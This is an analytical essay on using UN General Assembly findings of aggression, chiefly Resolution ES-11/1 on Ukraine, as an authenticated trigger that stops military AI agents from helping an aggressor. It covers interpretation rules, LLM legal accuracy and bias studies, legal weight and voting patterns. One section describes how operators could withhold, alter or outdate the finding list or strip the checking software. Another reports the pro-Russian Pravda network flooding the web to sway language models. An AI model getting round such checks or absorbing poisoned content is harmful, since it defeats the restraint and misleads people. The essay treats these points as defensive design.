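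*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found cases in which models were more accurate in other languages than in English, contrary to its initial hypothesis. Instead of relying on the English text alone, a system can read all six language versions of a resolution separately and send any disagreement to a person. This takes little work for a four-page document.

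### Rules of interpretation for a text that is not a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes two ways for an agent to interpret a treaty. In the first, the agent applies the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also takes account of later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning is still obscure or absurd, the interpreter may consult the negotiating records under Article 32.

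These rules assume parties with a common intention, but a resolution has no parties. ES-11/1 was adopted without the consent of the five states that voted against it. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that non-binding instruments fall outside the Convention, although lawyers often borrow its rules to interpret them. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, the International Court of Justice similarly held that the treaty rules may give guidance on interpreting Security Council resolutions, but that an interpreter may also need to examine what Council members said when they adopted the text, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN bodies and affected states.

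The first part of Article 31 works well for an Assembly finding. Read in context, "this unlawful use of force" in paragraph 10 of ES-11/1 refers to Russia's invasion, and the preamble gives the date. Later resolutions can take the place of later agreements. The other steps are less suitable for an agent. If it looked for all relevant rules of international law, it could have to search an enormous body of treaties and cases, and it would end up deciding for itself whether the war was lawful, which was the Assembly's job. Speeches are useful for explaining a vote, such as Spain's abstention on the Golan text, but delegates also use them to put their own interpretation on a text they failed to change.

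The second approach in *Treaty-Following AI* is to write special rules. The Vienna Convention lets the parties give a term a special meaning, and they can set up a tribunal or other body with final authority on interpretation. That body could also rule on hypothetical cases, so that agents have precedents before a dispute arises. This approach suits a resolution better, but it needs one adjustment because a government or developer cannot change what the Assembly meant. It can instead publish the rules its own agents will use to interpret the Assembly's texts, including which words count as a finding and the test for a continuing campaign. A small panel could then decide the cargo ship case before it happens.

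Special rules also limit a problem that Maas and Olasunkanmi raise about impartiality. Instead of the best reading of a text, government lawyers often choose a defensible one that favours their client, and a state may want its AI agents to do the same. ES-11/1 leaves little room for this on Russia's conduct but a good deal on Belarus's. If the panel has already published a grade for Belarus, an agent working for Belarus can't choose a more favourable reading.

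### How well language models read international law

The legal scholars Deeks and Hollis (2025) tested ChatGPT and Meta AI on customary international law. ChatGPT correctly answered that custom bans torture but not the death penalty. It was much weaker on evidence. As evidence of the views of a group of African, Asian and Latin American states on responsibility for armed groups, it cited only a report on equality for gay and transgender people in Africa, which did not give those views. It also asserted that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, then admitted that it had no evidence.

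Identifying custom is harder than reading a resolution, because the evidence is scattered across the statements and conduct of nearly two hundred states. With a resolution, a designer can guard against invented evidence by requiring the model to give a paragraph number and the exact words for each field. An ordinary program can then check that those words appear in the official file. This catches made-up quotations, but not real ones that the model has misunderstood.

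Newer models also seem to know rules better than they apply them. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on invented scenarios about the right to water. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored between 51% and 58% overall. They picked the right rule from a list 72% to 77% of the time, but ranked several applicable rules correctly in only 18% to 24% of attempts. The ranking result deserves little weight because the researchers set a strict threshold and concede that the task barely tests application, and expert reviewers rated this question type lowest. The study was also a small pilot on a subject far from war, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Still, it supports giving the model the easier job of finding a stated rule in a text.

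Bias is a more specific worry, because a finding of aggression always names a country. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) tested seven open models on 61 fictional scenarios, five of them about the crime of aggression. Each model answered every scenario twice, with the two countries swapped the second time. Another model scored how differently the two answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15. Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the researchers compared hostile pairs, such as Russia and Ukraine, with pairs of fictional countries and pairs of real countries not in conflict. Every model was less even-handed with the hostile pairs, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Russia and Ukraine had the second-highest average score, after China and Taiwan. One Chinese model, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22% of the hostile pairs.

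Copying a finding from a document leaves less room for bias than giving a legal opinion on invented events, which is the task Abboud and colleagues set. A designer can reduce bias further by replacing the countries' names with "State A" and "State B" before the model reads the paragraph, then having a program restore them. When the researchers hid the names from their scoring model this way, its scores hardly changed, which suggests that hiding names does little harm to a model's ability to compare texts. Replacing the names would not fully disguise ES-11/1, however, because a model would recognise the phrase "special military operation".

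*WARBENCH* (2026) found that models planning military operations broke the law mainly because they failed to identify a legal constraint that applied, rather than because they identified it and went ahead. Refusals also varied by region, and no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence there was no milder than elsewhere. An agent that decides for itself when to check for a finding would probably miss some, so the surrounding software should look up the record for every task that involves force.

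### Who should keep the records

Human coders could do the whole job, because the Assembly adopts a few hundred resolutions a year and only a handful concern the use of force. Two lawyers working separately could code ES-11/1 in an afternoon and compare their answers. Their agreement would depend heavily on the instructions. In the bias study, two annotators using defined scales had an agreement score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In the human rights study, two annotators judging whether a model's proposed remedies were good enough scored only 0.02. Most fields in the record are closer to the first task because the coder is looking for particular words, but scope and the identity of unnamed actors are closer to the second.

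A model can read every resolution within minutes of publication, including those a person might skip because of their titles, such as the 2024 one on nuclear safety. But if each government uses its own model, two agents may record the same text differently, and a neighbouring state will not be able to check either record. The best use of a model is probably to search everything the Assembly adopts and draft entries for people to approve.

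The third option is a published list, kept by a body that does not deploy military AI and used by every agent under the restraint. A university, a group of small states or an office of the UN Secretariat might keep it. Everyone could see whether the restraint applied to a given war, and a government that disagreed with an entry could object in public. But the keeper would become a target, because a powerful state that had lost a vote by a wide margin might find it easier to pressure a few officials than the whole Assembly. The keeper would be less exposed if it had little discretion, which is a good reason to reserve grade A for explicit findings and to publish the coders' disagreements with the result.

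### Getting the record to the agent

A military system may have no connection to the public internet and receive only the information its operator supplies. A developer that cannot alter a model after delivery cannot add a new finding to it. The operator could leave out a resolution, pass on an altered copy, or supply a list from before the vote. Without the correct finding, an agent might keep helping with a war that most of the world had called aggression.

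Even an agent with full access to public text can be misled, because states can fill that text with their own version of events. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses a warning by Deeks and Hollis that a model's interpretation of the law may depend more on the quantity of material it processes than on its source. That would give governments a reason to produce a great deal of it. The same article cites 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time.

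An agent that takes its findings only from an authenticated list is much less exposed to this. A treaty-following agent may have to consult years of state practice, which nobody can fully certify, whereas ES-11/1 is one document with a known fingerprint, followed by a few later resolutions. Flooding the internet with articles could not change Russia's entry from A to D, though it could still affect how the model interprets a borderline task.

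Digital signatures protect the list on its way to the agent. The keeper signs each entry with a secret key, and the agent uses a matching public key to check that the entry is genuine and unchanged. A signature alone doesn't reveal a missing entry, so the keeper can also make the list append-only, with each entry including the fingerprint of the one before. Deleting an entry from the middle then breaks the chain. Abboud and colleagues stored their test results in append-only records with fingerprints, so the technique is already used in research. An operator could still supply a genuine but outdated list. To guard against this, the keeper could give every list an expiry date so that the agent can tell when it is out of date.

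Independent copies help if the keeper gives in to pressure or loses control of its key. Several institutions in different countries could each hold and sign a copy of the list, and the agent could require most of the signed copies to match. Outsiders could also compare the copies with the UN's files and report any differences.

All of these checks run on equipment that the operator controls. A government that can replace the public key or remove the checking software can defeat them. Other states would therefore need to inspect the installed system, and few armed forces would welcome that. Even with a genuine and current list, the agent depends on its operator's description of the task. It could match the coordinates of a strike to Ukraine, but an order to schedule fuel deliveries to a depot inside Russia might contain nothing linking the work to the war.

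## What an Assembly vote counts for in law

A government could accept that its AI agent has an accurate record of Resolution ES-11/1 and still reasonably object that the resolution has no legal force. Assembly resolutions like the one demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, adopted in June 2025 by 149 votes to 12, "are not legally binding" but carry political and moral weight, according to UN News' *UN General Assembly adopts Gaza ceasefire resolution by overwhelming majority*. A restraint on the agent probably doesn't need a binding resolution, though, if someone with authority over the agent has chosen to act on what the Assembly finds.

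### Recommendations and determinations

The Charter's main articles on what the Assembly may do about a war give it the power to make recommendations. Article 10 lets it discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations to members or to the Security Council. Article 11 applies this to peace and security, and requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council. Article 14 covers recommendations for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, including one that results from a violation of the Charter. Ramsden (2021), in *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability*, notes that in 1945 delegates voted 26 to 1 against a Philippine proposal to give the Assembly legislative power. Under Article 25, however, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

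The International Court of Justice first had to distinguish the General Assembly's powers from the Security Council's in a dispute over peacekeeping costs. Several states, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay for UN peacekeepers in the Congo and the Middle East, and some argued that only the Council could authorise such spending. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the court decided by nine votes to five that these were ordinary expenses of the organisation, which members had to share.

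Article 24 gives the Security Council "primary" responsibility for peace, but the International Court of Justice (1962) held that this responsibility is not exclusive. The "action" that Article 11 reserves for the Council is coercive action, such as an order to an aggressor backed by force. Although the Assembly cannot take such action, its powers are "not merely hortatory". It can decide some matters outright, including the budget, and it can recommend measures on particular conflicts. Ramsden infers that the Assembly must also be able to judge whether a situation threatens peace, since it could hardly make sensible recommendations otherwise.

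The ban on coercion would matter if the Assembly ordered states to switch off an aggressor's AI systems. It matters much less if a government or developer has decided beforehand that its AI agents will stop helping any state the Assembly finds to be an aggressor, because the Assembly then coerces nobody and may not know about that decision.

Nine years later the Court considered whether the Assembly can make findings against a named state. South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a mandate from the League of Nations. In 1966 the Assembly declared that South Africa had failed to meet its obligations, and it ended the mandate. Critics objected that the Assembly was not a court, had acted as judge in its own cause, and had not investigated the facts.

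The International Court of Justice (1971) rejected all three objections. It held that although the Assembly's powers are mainly to recommend, it can also adopt resolutions that "make determinations" in specific cases within its competence. Requiring a judicial decision would have left no remedy, because the Court had ruled in 1966 that individual states could not enforce the mandate. On the facts, South Africa had plainly refused to submit to supervision, as the Court itself had established in earlier cases.

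This is good authority for the view that the Assembly may name a state and say that it broke the law, but it only partly carries over to aggression, because the Assembly had inherited the League's job of supervising mandates and has no similar job of supervising how its members use force. Ending the mandate also did not remove South Africa from Namibia. The Assembly had to turn to the Council, which in 1970 declared South Africa's presence illegal. The Court held that members had to act on that declaration, but remarked that calling a situation illegal does not by itself end it, and Namibia did not become independent until 1990.

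### Three claims about a resolution

Arguments about the legal weight of a resolution such as ES-11/1 often mix up three claims: that it binds Russia, that it is evidence of what the law on the use of force is, and that it is evidence that Russia's invasion broke that law. A lawyer can reject the first claim and still accept the other two.

The Court relied on Assembly resolutions as evidence of the law when it decided Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986. An American reservation prevented it from applying the Charter directly, so it had to establish whether customary law also bans the use of force. A customary rule requires a general practice and a belief among states that the law requires the practice. The Court found evidence of that belief in how states had treated certain Assembly resolutions, especially a 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which restates the ban and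 which the Assembly adopted without a vote. It reasoned that a state consenting to such a text accepts the rule in it.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said that a non-binding resolution can help to show that a rule exists, depending on its content and the conditions of its adoption, and that a series of resolutions can show a rule emerging. The Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons unlawful many times since 1961. But large numbers of states had voted against those resolutions or abstained, so the Court found that the resolutions did not establish a rule against using nuclear weapons.

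Some lawyers give such votes less legal weight. Ramsden cites Stephen Schwebel, later a president of the Court, who doubted in 1979 that states mean what they say when they vote for texts declaring the law. At the other extreme, Bin Cheng argued that a resolution can instantly create customary law where no law existed before. Corten and Koutroulis take a more moderate position in their analysis of the invasion of Ukraine. They follow the method of the Nicaragua judgment and count both the vetoed Council draft and ES-11/1 as signs that most states still upheld the ban on force.

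This kind of evidence is of little use for restraining an AI agent, because governments seldom dispute the ban itself. Waltz, for example, did not dispute it when he defended the Venezuela operation. The agent instead needs evidence about the particular act.

Courts have been more cautious about using resolutions for that purpose. In October 2003 the Assembly stated that Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory contradicted international law, and two months later it asked the Court about the legal consequences. The Court held that it first had to decide for itself whether the wall was illegal, rather than rely on the Assembly's finding. In July 2004 it agreed with the Assembly that the wall broke international law.

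Ramsden describes a case in which the Court relied more heavily on the Assembly. In 2020 it ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya while a genocide case brought by The Gambia continued, drawing on Assembly resolutions about their treatment. At that stage, however, an applicant has to show only that the rights it claims are plausible. Ramsden also quotes a warning by the legal scholar Marko Öberg that the Assembly's determinations should not bind the Court, because the Court establishes facts so carefully. Similarly, the Rome Statute leaves judges of the International Criminal Court free to reach their own conclusion if an outside body determines that a state has committed aggression.

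These examples support treating an Assembly determination as persuasive evidence that an act was unlawful. That is enough for an anchor, because the agent needs only evidence from outside the Russian government that the invasion was probably aggression. ES-11/1 can provide this even if it did not bind Russia or create any law.

How good a sign it is depends on a ratio. Let *D* be an Assembly determination against a state, *U* the case in which its war is unlawful and *L* the case in which it is lawful. The determination multiplies the odds that the war is unlawful by

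*P*(*D* | *U*) / *P*(*D* | *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the Assembly condemns 1 unlawful war in 10 and 1 lawful war in 200. A condemnation then multiplies the odds that a war was unlawful by 20. Silence multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.995, or about 0.9, so it provides almost no information. Measuring the real ratio would require lawyers to agree on which past wars were lawful, and political voting lowers the ratio whenever it leads the Assembly to condemn a state that was defending itself. But the example shows that Assembly votes can be a useful anchor even if they miss most unlawful wars, provided nobody reads silence as approval.

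### Adopting a finding as a trigger

The main reply to the objection that Assembly votes are not binding is that people can agree to act on a statement that would not otherwise bind them. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. For example, a lease can tie the rent to an official price index. The statistics office has no power over the landlord or the tenant, but the lease obliges the tenant to pay more when the index rises.

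States have done the same with the Assembly. Ramsden cites the international lawyer Louis Sohn, who wrote in 1948 that states can agree in advance to be bound by Assembly recommendations, which would then be as effective between them as laws. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, all permanent members of the Security Council, had made such an agreement in the 1947 peace treaty with Italy. They promised to accept whatever the Assembly recommended for Italy's African colonies if they could not settle the colonies' future themselves within a year. They failed to agree, and in 1949 the Assembly recommended independence for Libya, which became independent in December 1951.

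Öberg (2005), in *The Legal Effects of Resolutions of the UN Security Council*, distinguishes a resolution's substantive effects, such as binding or authorising a state, from its causative effects, in which a determination of fact or law brings a substantive effect into existence. If a clause required AI agents to refuse to assist a state after an Assembly determination, the determination would have an effect much like a causative one, although the duty would come from the clause.

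A clause that names Assembly determinations as a trigger could appear in a treaty, a contract or a developer's usage policy. *Treaty-Following AI* does not treat AI agents as legal actors with duties of their own, so it makes no sense to ask whether ES-11/1 binds an agent built on that model. The agent follows the text its designers gave it. If that text includes such a clause, the state's obligation comes from having accepted the text.

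Even a binding decision does not guarantee compliance. The Court's 1986 judgment for Nicaragua bound the United States, which had stopped taking part in the case. The United States did not comply, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to do so. A restraint built into the software would hold back the government's AI agents even if the government did not respect the finding, unless the government removed the restraint.

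Writing the Assembly's judgment into a contract therefore creates an obligation, or at least a working rule, and a trigger that the government cannot reinterpret whenever it likes. But it does not make the judgment more accurate, and if the Assembly is wrong about who started a war, the contract makes the effects of that mistake more serious.

It also does not fully supply democratic authority. A government that ratifies a treaty with such a clause has consented through the process its constitution requires, which partly answers Thayer's complaint about private vetoes. A government that signs a contract with such a clause has also consented, though with less public scrutiny. If a developer puts the clause in its own policy, nobody outside the company has agreed to it.

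Consent is also weaker when the clause covers future votes. A clause could refer only to ES-11/1, which the parties can read before they sign, or to any determination the Assembly may later adopt, including one against a party to the agreement. The open-ended version is the one useful for restraint, since few governments would sign a clause about a war they were already fighting, but signing it means trusting votes that have not happened. American courts have been wary of such open-ended commitments. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the ozone layer, as law it could enforce, partly because of constitutional doubts about letting an international body make law. A procurement contract might avoid that difficulty because it would not claim to make law.

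### How institutions have used the Ukraine resolutions

Several European institutions already rely on the Assembly's resolutions about Ukraine, though not all in the way an AI restraint would.

The Register of Damage comes closest to treating the finding of aggression as settled. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, created it in May 2023 after a non-binding recommendation from the Assembly in Resolution ES-11/5. The founding states set it up through an enlarged partial agreement, which lets some members and outside states run a project without the other members. The Register's official name includes the words "Aggression of the Russian Federation against Ukraine", and its staff collect claims and evidence without a prior trial on whether the invasion was lawful. But the Register only keeps records and cannot order Russia to pay, so Russia would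 not yet lose any money if the finding were wrong.

The finding matters more in the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine, which is meant to try the leaders most responsible. Ukraine and the Council of Europe signed the agreement on 25 June 2025. To convict, the judges must find an act of aggression that was a "manifest violation" of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale. Article 2(3) of the Statute requires them to "take into account" the 1974 definition and all relevant Assembly resolutions on Ukraine when they decide whether the violation was manifest.

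That wording requires the judges to consider the resolutions, but not to agree with them. The Statute defines an act of aggression separately, in words close to Article 1 of the 1974 text, and mentions the Ukraine resolutions only on the question of whether the violation was manifest. The prosecutor must still prove each defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The International Law Blog's *The Crime of Aggression* (2025) notes that the Statute departs from the International Criminal Court's definition by leaving out the list of aggressive acts in Article 3 of the 1974 text and by including the Ukraine resolutions.

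The agreement's preamble cites many of those resolutions. One of them, Resolution 79/184 of December 2024, condemned Russia's "war of aggression" as a violation of Article 2(4), so the Assembly was still using its most direct language two months before the softer texts of February 2025. An agent's record for Russia should include that resolution as confirmation of the 2022 finding.

According to *Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine*, the tribunal did not yet exist in March 2026, so no judge had decided how much weight to give the resolutions. Its first phase can begin only once it has enough money for the set-up and twelve months of work, plus pledges for another twenty-four.

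In June 2025 the Council of Europe (2025) opened membership of the tribunal's management committee to its own members and observers, the European Union, states that had helped to plan the tribunal, and any other state that had voted for Resolution ES-11/6 in February 2023. The last condition is close to a machine-readable trigger, because anyone can check it against the published roll call without interpreting the resolution. The vote serves as proof of a state's support, but not as proof that Russia committed aggression. A state that voted yes in 2023 stays eligible even if it has since changed its position.

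In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for killings, torture, the transfer of children and many other violations in Ukraine. The court did not confirm the Assembly's judgment, though it is sometimes cited as having done so. It summarised the Assembly's resolutions in the background to the case and cited ES-11/1 as part of a "widespread condemnation" of Russia. For evidence of what had happened on the ground, it used other material, including the findings of a UN commission of inquiry and reports by expert missions.

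The judges expressly declined to rule on whether the invasion was lawful. They were applying the European Convention on Human Rights, and neither Ukraine nor the Netherlands had asked them to consider the law on resorting to force. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, defends this as pragmatic, because a state can violate the Convention in a lawful war and an unlawful war does not automatically violate it. An AI system could fairly easily mistake the judgment for a finding of aggression, since the judges used the word "invasion" throughout and said Russia aimed to destroy Ukraine as an independent state.

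### No evidence, no reasons and no appeal

The best argument against relying on the Assembly is that it does not work like a court. Nobody cross-examined witnesses before it adopted ES-11/1. The Assembly published no judgment explaining why Russia's claim of self-defence failed, and Russia could not appeal to a higher body. Russia and Ukraine both voted on the resolution, whereas no court would let the parties sit among the judges. Ramsden concludes that the usual rules of procedural fairness do not legally bind the Assembly, although by custom the accused state may speak and explain its vote.

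Ramsden discusses the lawyer Oscar Schachter, who wrote in 1964 that states in a political body vote partly in their own interest, but thought that their shared interest in the rules would moderate the bias. Christian Tomuschat, writing about human rights, accepted that such bodies have "great difficulties" in being fair and objective, yet thought that a judgment by states acting together carries more weight than one by experts. It may carry more political weight, but that is a poor reason to think it more accurate, and an anchor needs to be accurate.

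The lack of evidence matters more in some wars than in others. The basic facts of Russia's invasion were already plain, so a hearing would have added little to them. The Court gave a similar answer in the Namibia case, where South Africa's conduct was beyond dispute. That answer would not work for a clash at sea in which each navy says the other fired first. The Assembly can order an inquiry in such cases. The committee it appointed on the Soviet intervention in Hungary heard 111 witnesses, and the Assembly endorsed its report in September 1957, ten months after the intervention. An agent's record could note whether an inquiry had reported before the vote, so that a designer could require one when the facts are in dispute.

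The lack of stated reasons matters less if the restraint covers only the war that the resolution names. The agent then needs to know that the Assembly found aggression, but not which of Russia's arguments failed. It would need the reasons to apply the finding to a different war, which is another argument for keeping each finding narrow.

The lack of an appeal is harder to fix. The Assembly can revoke a finding or ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but both steps require a vote that a newly condemned state would probably lose. A mistaken finding could therefore restrain an innocent government's agents for years. A treaty or contract could include its own review panel, but a panel that could overrule the Assembly would become the final authority, and the parties would have to agree on its members.

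Waiting for a court would avoid most of these faults, but usually no court has the power to decide. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice issued a binding order that Russia suspend its military operations. Ukraine could bring that case only under the Genocide Convention, on the basis that Russia had accused it of genocide. In 2024 the Court allowed the case to go ahead on whether Ukraine had committed genocide, a separate question from whether Russia's invasion broke the Charter. Under its own rules, the International Criminal Court could not try Russia's leaders for aggression, so Ukraine and its partners designed a special tribunal. By July 2025, more than three years into the war, no international court had ruled on whether the invasion broke the Charter.

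The proof a restraint should require also depends on its consequences. The Special Tribunal could imprison people, so it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Weaker evidence seems acceptable for an agent that declines to plan a strike, because the government loses only some software and its officers can still do the planning. That argument holds only while armed forces can manage without their AI systems. If a country came to depend on them for air defence, a mistaken vote could leave it unable to protect its own cities, and it would have a strong claim to a hearing first.

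## How states vote and what moves their votes

An Assembly vote is good evidence about a war only if states vote at least partly on what happened in it. States also vote with their allies, arms suppliers and neighbours, and those ties exist before any war begins. If a researcher could predict the roll call on ES-11/1 from these ties alone, an AI agent would learn nothing from the vote that it couldn't learn from a list of the ties.

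### Regional groups and caucuses

The UN's 193 members fall into five regional groups, which mainly allocate seats on UN bodies and do not direct their members' votes. The table counts the United States as a member of the Western group, though it is formally an observer there. Each cell gives the states for, against, abstaining and not voting.

| Regional group | Members | ES-11/1, March 2022 | ES-11/7, February 2025 |
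|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 28–1–17–8 | 13–8–24–9 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 37–2–13–2 | 22–3–27–2 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 28–0–4–1 | 15–2–12–4 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 29–0–0–0 | 27–2–0–0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 19–2–1–1 | 16–3–2–2 |

All 93 states that voted for ES-11/7 had also voted for ES-11/1. Of the other 48 states that had voted for ES-11/1, 35 abstained on ES-11/7, seven voted against it and six did not vote. Support fell most steeply in Africa, where it had been weak from the start. *How African states voted on Russia's war in Ukraine*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, counts 140 African votes in favour, 18 against and 166 abstentions or absences across the first six resolutions of the emergency session.

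Caucuses draw members from several of these groups. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961, has about 120 members that want to stay out of great-power blocs. Its members split over Ukraine in 2022, when Kenya and Zambia voted for ES-11/1 while India and South Africa abstained. European Union members vote together far more consistently, and in February 2025 only Hungary voted differently from the rest.

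A disciplined caucus could decide most votes. If all 54 African states voted against a resolution, it would need 108 votes from the other 139 members to pass.

### Measuring alignment from past votes

Political scientists estimate a state's alignment from its whole voting record. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses roll-call votes from 1946 to 2012 to give each state a score, called an "ideal point", on a single scale of attitudes to the US-led liberal order. Later releases of the data extend the scores past 2012.

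In simplified form, the model gives state *i* in year *t* a position *θ*, and gives resolution *v* a number *β* for how sharply it divides states along the scale. The state's support for the resolution is

*S* = *β*ᵥ *θ*ᵢₜ + *ε*,

where *ε* is random noise with a standard normal distribution. The state votes yes if *S* is above an upper cutoff, no if it is below a lower cutoff, and abstains in between. The model estimates the positions and the cutoffs together from the votes cast. Because the agenda changes from year to year, Bailey and colleagues also use the content of the resolutions to keep scores comparable over time. Otherwise a state could seem to move when only the questions had changed.

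Suppose a resolution has *β* = 2, an upper cutoff of 0 and a lower cutoff of −3. A state at +1 votes yes 98% of the time. A state at 0 votes yes half the time and otherwise almost always abstains. A state at −1 votes yes 2% of the time, votes no 16% of the time, and abstains the rest of the time. An analyst who knew these numbers could forecast most of the roll call without reading the resolution.

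However, the forecast depends on the cutoffs, which differ from one resolution to another. If an invasion shocks states that normally keep their distance from Washington, the upper cutoff drops and more of them vote yes. Something like this seems to have happened in 2022. Between 1990 and 2021, the United States and Russia opposed each other on about half of all recorded votes, and Russia supported the resolution in most of those cases. Since nearly all resolutions pass, Russia was usually in the majority, but only four other states joined it in voting against ES-11/1.

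The Cold War votes also suggest that the facts of a case affect how states vote. The Assembly deplored the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan in 1980 and the American-led intervention in Grenada in 1983, each with just over 100 votes. A majority that voted purely by camp would have condemned one and excused the other. The majority included many small states, which had an interest in the rule against invasion because they could be invaded themselves.

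Ideal points don't measure bias. A state may sit far from the United States on the scale because it objects to all foreign intervention, which would make it a better judge of aggression.

### Who abstained on Ukraine

Yes votes correlate strongly with arms supply. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that nearly 90% of the countries that import more weapons from the United States than from Russia voted for the February 2023 resolution, against less than 20% of those that import more from Russia. It adds that nobody knows whether the weapons caused the votes, since Russia's customers are often close to Russia in other ways. Counts of abstainers that trade arms with Russia are cited more often but are weaker evidence, because many states that voted yes had bought Russian weapons too. Army Technology's *Russian arms buyers abstain from condemning aggression in Ukraine*, for example,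 found that 26 of the 35 abstainers on ES-11/1 had arms transfers with Russia between 2010 and 2021.

In PONARS Eurasia's *United We Stand with Russia*, the political scientist Mariya Omelicheva analysed the votes on ES-11/1 and on the resolution that suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council. States that had bought Russian arms, received Russian development or COVID-19 aid, or had more operators carrying the Russian broadcaster RT were more likely to abstain or vote no. Russia presumably sent aid and television to countries it expected to be receptive, so these links probably overstate how much either affected votes.

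Amighini and Garcia-Herrero (2023), in *What really influences United Nations voting on Ukraine?*, found that trade with Russia, defence agreements with it and membership of China's Belt and Road investment programme all influenced developing countries' positions.

Some of these ties date from the Cold War. *The Soviet Legacy and the Global South's Reactions to Russian Invasion* (2026) covers 105 developing countries and the first six resolutions of the emergency session. Countries that received more Soviet aid or arms during the Cold War were more likely to abstain, stay away or vote no. The result held in a comparison of the thirty largest recipients of economic aid with otherwise similar countries, except on Russia's suspension from the Human Rights Council and on reparations. South Africa does less than half a percent of its trade with Russia but abstained on all six resolutions, and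 leaders of its ruling party, the African National Congress, still speak of Soviet help against apartheid. Rwanda has close military ties with Russia today but no history of Soviet support, and it voted for ES-11/1.

The same study used surveys from before the invasion to look at African respondents over fifty with a university degree, the people most like those in government. Its model predicts that 30% of this group viewed Russia's influence very positively in countries that had received large amounts of Soviet aid, compared with 8% elsewhere. The group included only 512 people.

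None of this shows that the abstainers thought Russia's war was lawful. Most of these studies count an abstention as pro-Russian, which suits a study of diplomacy but would be a mistake in an AI agent's record. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, reports that Western officials read China's abstentions as a coded rebuke to Putin. Support for Ukraine also came from outside the Western democracies, with 28 African states voting for ES-11/1.

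Wessel and Deen (2026), in *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster*, sorted states by their votes on eleven pro-Ukrainian resolutions. Some always vote for Ukraine, some always abstain or are absent, and five, including North Korea and Belarus, nearly always side with Russia. Others vote for Ukraine unless a resolution goes beyond condemnation, for example by demanding reparations. Wessel and Deen conclude that practical interests such as food supplies and trade may influence votes much more than whether a government believes Russia's account of the war.

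The studies explain fairly well which states withheld support in 2022, but much less well why 141 voted in favor. The reasons for the votes in favor matter more to a designer, because the restraint would depend on the Assembly's finding and ignore the abstentions.

### Aid and pressure

Researchers have looked for vote buying since at least 1964, when Hayward Alker found that US aid affected votes on some subjects, including whether to admit Communist China. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General* (2020) describes how later work went from treating Assembly votes as a background variable to treating them as something aid might buy.

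Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele tested whether US aid buys votes in the General Assembly, using data on 143 countries (*Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, 2006). The version published in 2008, which covers 1973 to 2002, reports strong evidence that countries receiving more US aid voted with the United States more often. Grants and general budget support had the clearest effect, probably because governments can spend that money as they like. Aid from the other large Western donors and Japan showed no comparable pattern.

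This finding describes average behaviour over thirty years of mostly routine votes. It doesn't show that aid could change a government's vote on an invasion, where its own security and its public's opinion matter more. Donors also give aid to friendly governments, and no statistical control removes that problem completely.

Asia Centre's *Chinese Official Lending and Bilateral Political Alignment* found that China's loans had largely failed to build a coalition, and that trade and investment did more to improve relations. This finding is compatible with the Belt and Road result, because a country may join the programme when it is already close to China.

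Pressure can also come as a simple request. In February 2025 the United States sent letters asking UN members to support its own draft on Ukraine, according to a Suspilne report cited in the Kyiv Independent's *UN adopts Ukraine's resolution condemning Russia's invasion, US votes against*. Before the February 2026 vote, Ukraine's foreign minister called other governments himself, and his ministry aimed for a little over 90 votes, Euromaidan Press reported. The resolution got 107, though its text was also softer than its predecessors'.

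### The American vote in February 2025

The United States co-sponsored ES-11/1 in March 2022 and voted for the anniversary resolution in February 2023. In February 2025 it voted against ES-11/7, alongside Russia. It then supported the resolution on Ukrainian children that December and abstained on the ceasefire text in February 2026.

By February 2025, the United States had a new president and a new plan for ending the war, but the facts of the 2022 invasion had not changed. Russian troops were still in Ukraine, and no new evidence had come out to support Russia's claim of self-defence. ES-11/7 was a different text from ES-11/1, so by voting against it the United States had not formally voted that the invasion was lawful. But an agent that treated each vote as new evidence about the invasion would have become less sure of Russia's guilt because of an American election.

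A few states clearly changed their votes along with Washington. The Diplomat's *How Did Asian Countries Vote in the 2025 UN Resolution* (2025) points to the Marshall Islands, Palau and Micronesia, three Pacific states whose compacts with the United States give them money and military protection. All three voted yes in 2022, but in 2025 the Marshall Islands and Palau voted no and Micronesia abstained. Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which also depend on American protection, kept voting for Ukraine.

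Wessel and Deen label one category of states "US followers", but they say some of these governments may only have wanted to avoid choosing between the United States and Ukraine.

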